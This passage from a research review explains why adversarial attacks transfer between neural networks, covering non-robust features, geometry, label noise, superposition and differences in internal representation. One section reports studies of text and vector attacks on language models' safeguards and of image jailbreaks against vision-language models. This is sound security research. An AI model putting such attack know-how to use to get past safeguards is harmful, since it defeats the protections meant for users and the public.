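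A second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), shows that the definition can also count a robust, useful pattern as fragile when it is mixed with meaningless noise. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that their theory allows this but argue that their experiment rules it out. An attack on such a mixture would change only the noise, so the new network would link the visible pattern to the wrong label and fail on ordinary images.

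Engstrom and colleagues also answer Eric Wallace's objection that the new network may be copying the first one. Wallace had shown that networks can learn from a model's wrong labels even without attacks. For example, if a mediocre model labels every picture with a green background "frog", a new network can learn from those labels that green suggests a frog, which is often true. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network can't be copying weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. They agree that it copies useful patterns, since that is their own explanation of the result.

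Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some attacks exploit no shared pattern. Nakkiran searched for alterations that fooled one network but not ten retrained copies of it. These attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on the original network and 0.8% of the time on a newly trained copy, where ordinary attacks succeeded 52.1% of the time. A network trained on the altered images with new labels classified only 2.5% of ordinary images correctly, so it had learned nothing useful from the alterations.

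Engstrom and colleagues accept this result. They never claimed that every attack exploits real patterns, and they point out that the attacks that failed to transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing.

The number of attacks that exploit such quirks depends on how strong the attacks are. Crawford and colleagues ran each attacked image and its original through four retrained copies of the network. They counted an attack as exploiting a quirk of the first network if the copies gave nearly the same output for both images.

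| Limit on the change, in brightness levels | Successful attacks that exploit a quirk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

A tester who uses only weak attacks will therefore mostly find weaknesses specific to one trained network, and may wrongly conclude that architectures share few weaknesses. This also fits Szegedy and colleagues' early finding that larger alterations transfer better between networks.

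The method measures shared patterns by whether copies respond to them, so it can't independently prove that shared patterns cause transfer. But another difference supports the distinction. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured attacked images, which returned 86% of those attacked using Nakkiran's method to the correct class, but only 4.5% of ordinary attacked images.

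### The same data with another objective

A pattern that helps a network name objects may be useless for other purposes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images made to contain only the fragile patterns, using three objectives other than classification: matching altered copies of a picture (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned.

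On CIFAR-10, the fragile patterns gave the contrastive network 43% of the accuracy it reached with ordinary images, while images containing only robust patterns gave it 79%. The lowest figure for fragile patterns across the four cases, which included ordinary supervised training, was 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts for one kind of training and not features in any wider sense.

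They also found that attacks transferred well between three architectures trained to name objects (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3), but poorly between a ResNet-50 trained to name objects and one trained by contrastive learning. In this experiment, the training objective affected transfer much more than the architecture did.

But all three of those architectures are convolutional. Hwang and colleagues' 69 models included transformers, and in that study changing the architecture reduced transfer more than changing the training regime did. The two results are compatible if convolutional networks resemble one another more than they resemble transformers. To settle the matter, someone would have to train both a convolutional network and a transformer with each objective and compare all four models.

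Li and colleagues' results make "the data" too simple an explanation for the shared weakness, because the objective affects which patterns in the data a network uses. The results don't refute the relabelling experiment, which was about networks that name objects.

### What geometry guarantees for any classifier

In high dimensions, some inputs have errors nearby whatever the classifier. Suppose that an input consists of d numbers, each drawn independently from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Let p be the probability that a classifier gets a random input wrong. A classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, then gives

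share of inputs within distance ε of an error ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the bell curve falls below z.

Take a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time, and let the attacker move an input by a distance of 4.

1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33.
2. Adding 4 gives 1.67.
3. Φ(1.67) is about 0.95, so at least 95% of inputs lie within reach of an error.

A typical input with 3,072 numbers, as in a CIFAR-10 image, has a length of √3,072, or about 55, so a distance of 4 is only 7% of its length. Even if a classifier gets only one input in a million wrong, at least 23% of inputs are within that distance of an error. The theorem applies to any classifier, including convolutional networks and transformers.

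Real photographs don't meet the condition, because their pixels are far from independent. Ilyas and colleagues note that researchers can train reasonably robust classifiers on standard image sets, so theorems of this kind can't fully explain what happens in practice. The theorem also doesn't predict transfer, because two classifiers could both have errors near almost every input but in different directions. Geometry could therefore explain why attacks made for each architecture succeed, but not why the same altered image fools several of them.

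### Fragile solutions when a robust one exists

Training can produce a fragile classifier even when the data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran built a task with images that were all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and mislabeled 10% of them. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel.

Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but by the end of training a change of 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test image. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, seems to have produced the simple rule first and then distorted it to fit the wrong labels.

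This experiment used an artificial task and doesn't prove a general result about gradient descent. Real datasets contain wrong labels, and large networks often fit them, so something similar may happen in practice. Engstrom and colleagues note that networks trained on the black and white images stay robust if there are no wrong labels or overfitting. A tester can check for this cause by correcting the labels or attacking copies of the network saved early in training.

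Better training removes only part of the problem. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that still work well after small changes. When alterations were limited to one brightness level, the share of successful attacks that exploited quirks fell from 64% to 28%. But exploiting the shared patterns still took an average alteration of 0.38 on their scale, the same as before. An adversarially trained network required 1.61.

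### Features packed into shared directions

A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them share directions, which is called superposition. Activating one concept then slightly changes the readings for others, an effect called interference.

Suppose a network must decide which of four objects has the most evidence in its input, but can keep only two numbers. It stores (cat − ship) and (dog − truck). The first number is the score for "cat", and its negative is the score for "ship". The second number gives the scores for "dog" and "truck" in the same way.

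| Evidence | Cat | Dog | Ship | Truck | Cat score | Dog score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Cat |
| After the attack | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Dog |

The attacker changes the network's answer without altering the evidence for cats or dogs, even though "cat" still has the most evidence. Representing the concepts with two numbers works well on ordinary inputs as long as cats and ships rarely appear together. With four numbers, the network could keep the concepts separate and this attack would fail.

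In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied small networks with a similar task. They calculated the best attack from the arrangement of the concepts, and standard attacks matched it with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

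They also varied how the inputs occurred together in the training data, then tested transfer between copies with different random seeds.

- With unrelated inputs, training could arrange the concepts in many ways, and 5% of attacks transferred.
- With inputs that occurred in pairs, 33% transferred.
- With a pattern that linked all the classes, every copy learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

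In this account, the data determine the arrangement, which in turn determines what attacks transfer. But Stevinson and colleagues compared only models of the same design, so it is still a guess that different architectures would form matching arrangements.

Many real networks meet the basic condition. ResNet-18 chooses among 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 numbers, and Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096. Even a network with many dimensions may use only a few, because gradient descent tends towards solutions that use few dimensions, especially with strong weight decay. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay in a vision transformer, the number of dimensions it effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and interference predicted the attacks' side effects on other classes much better (the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79).

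Interference doesn't explain every attack. When Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer before the final classifier to two dimensions for ten classes, the correlation was 0.89. With ten dimensions it was only 0.16, yet some attacks still succeeded. They therefore claim that interference is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that crowding may be the main cause. In small networks, more crowding mostly made attacks more damaging, although vulnerability dipped when concepts sat in opposite pairs, like the cat and the ship in the example. Adversarial training also reduced crowding in these networks. In a real ResNet18, they could test only the effect of adversarial training on crowding. Adversarially trained versions were easier to break down into separate concepts,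 which is indirect evidence of less crowding. Nobody has yet reduced crowding directly in a network of that size and measured whether the network became more robust.

Interference can affect both convolutional networks and transformers, but it may affect narrower designs more. The number of dimensions is part of an architecture, so a weakness caused by interference can be shared by different architectures and still vary in severity between them.

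### The same function with different internals

Two networks can give identical answers while representing the input differently internally. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference matters for some attacks but not others.

Take a network that turns an input x into a list of H internal numbers, φ(x), and then computes its output as w · φ(x). Build a second network whose internal numbers are Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is any invertible matrix, and give it the output weights Qᵀw. Its output is

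(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

so the two networks always agree. If an attacker changes the input to x + δ, they also agree on the changed input, and the attack carries over perfectly.

Now suppose the attacker adds δ to the internal numbers instead. The first network's output changes by w · δ, and the second's changes by

(Qᵀw) · δ = w · Qδ

The attack does the same damage only if w · Qδ equals w · δ, which is unlikely for an arbitrary Q.

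If Q is a rotation, the most damaging δ points in the direction of w, and the fraction of the damage that carries over is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. For a random rotation the average is zero, because the attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The average size of the effect, ignoring its direction, is about

√(2 / (πH))

With H = 4,096, this is √(2 / 12,868), or about 1.2%. With a quarter as many dimensions it would be about 2.5%, because the effect is inversely proportional to the square root of H. Only the chance of a large effect falls exponentially, although the paper's heading describes the fall in the effect itself as exponential. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance that a tenth or more of the damage carries over, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

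Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't compute exactly the same function and that their internals differ by more than a rotation. Models that perform equally well on ordinary inputs can also disagree on attacked ones, as Anwar and colleagues found with large transformers.

### Tests on image and language models

Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. Attacks on the pixels of an image worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the other copies as on the one they were made for. Attacks on internal layers worked on the copy they were made for but rarely on the others, though attacks on the first layer occasionally transferred. The limit on pixel changes was 0.25 or more, while attacks on CIFAR-10 usually stay near 0.03, so ordinary attacks probably transfer less easily than these did.

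Gupta and colleagues compared text attacks on language models' safeguards with attacks that feed the model a series of optimised vectors in place of words. Earlier work had found that some text attacks transfer between models. The vector attacks had little effect on independently developed models, even ones with the same number of internal dimensions, but they did transfer between versions of one Llama model that the team had fine-tuned on different data. Those versions had very similar internal vectors, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. The vector attacks varied a lot from run to run even on their original models, which limits what can be concluded from their failure to transfer.

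### Why image attacks failed between vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. In a common design, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network called a projector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. In 2024, Schaeffer et al. and Rando et al. separately reported that images optimised to defeat one such model's safeguards seemed not to work on others. This was surprising because attacks often transfer between image classifiers.

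Gupta and colleagues' explanation is that the language model receives a picture as internal vectors, not text. Each projector converts pictures in its own way, so an image attack behaves like an attack on the model's internals.

They tested the idea in two ways. First, they made text attacks against pairs of models from a set of 16 and tried them on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model, while sharing an image encoder made little difference. Second, they bypassed the encoder and projector by optimising the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks did transfer, which suggests that the projectors were the obstacle.

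The explanation goes beyond the proof, though. A complete vision-language model takes pixels as input, so an image attack would transfer perfectly between two models that computed the same function. When the attack fails to transfer, the models must be responding differently to altered images, and the projector experiment suggests where that difference arises. Rando and colleagues also found no transfer between Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start. Gupta and colleagues suspect a similar mismatch in those models but didn't test it.

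### Do capable models come to represent the world alike?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, holds that models develop increasingly similar internal representations as they grow. If so, a weakness in those representations could appear in every capable model, whatever its architecture. Gupta and colleagues suggest that even attacks on a model's internals might then start to transfer between models.

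Some evidence supports convergence. In Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformers, the arrangement of classes was highly consistent across random seeds, with similar classes such as cats and dogs close together. More accurate language models also tend to make more of the same errors, although models can give the same answers without having the same internals.

Other findings count against the idea that models converge. Gupta and colleagues compared independently developed language models using centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely two models agree on which inputs are similar. Some pairs scored 0.99, but others scored only about 0.4. In vision-language models, the projectors' output vectors were dissimilar for every pair tested. Li and colleagues' attacks transferred poorly between networks with different objectives. In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, transfer between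 copies got worse as the models grew, the opposite of what convergence would suggest.

The low cosine similarity between independent language models is weaker evidence. Unlike centred kernel alignment, cosine similarity is affected by rotations. Two models could therefore have the same representations up to a rotation and still have a cosine similarity near zero, like the two networks in the proof. Attacks on their internals would then fail to transfer between them even though the hypothesis was true. A better test would compare models of increasing size, measure both kinds of similarity, and check whether transfer rises with either. Gupta and colleagues leave the effect of scale to future work.

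### Which factor to change

The most direct way to separate the causes is to change one factor at a time. The table also shows whether each test needs a new attack or an unchanged one.

| Keep the same | Change | Attack | If it still succeeds | If it now fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, objective, other training settings | Architecture | Fresh | The cause is in the data, the training or geometry | Part of the architecture is responsible |
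| Everything except the seed | Random seed | Unchanged | Training finds the same flaw repeatedly | The flaw is a quirk of one set of weights |
| Architecture and data | Objective | Unchanged | The flaw doesn't depend on the objective | The objective helps to create the flaw |
| Architecture and objective | Data, with fragile patterns removed | Fresh | Geometry, crowding or training remains | The removed patterns were responsible |
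| Architecture and objective | Wrong labels corrected, or training stopped early | Fresh | Overfitting isn't the main cause | Overfitting is responsible |
| Data and objective | More dimensions | Fresh | Crowding isn't the main cause | Interference is responsible |
| Input-output function | Internal representation | Unchanged | The attack works through the input | The attack depends on the internals |

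Most real results fall between the last two columns. For example, removing fragile patterns raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 21.9%, so those patterns explain some of the vulnerability, and the causes in the other rows would have to explain the rest.

A weakness may also depend on the data and the architecture in combination. Engstrom and colleagues allow that only certain architectures may be able to learn some fragile patterns. Changing either the data or the architecture would then remove the weakness, and a tester who changed only one would wrongly conclude that it was the sole cause. Training both architectures on both versions of the data would show that the weakness requires the combination.

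Tseng and colleagues changed the architecture in Go, and the weakness remained. They suspect self-play, which researchers could test by training the same network on games from another source and running a new attack against it.
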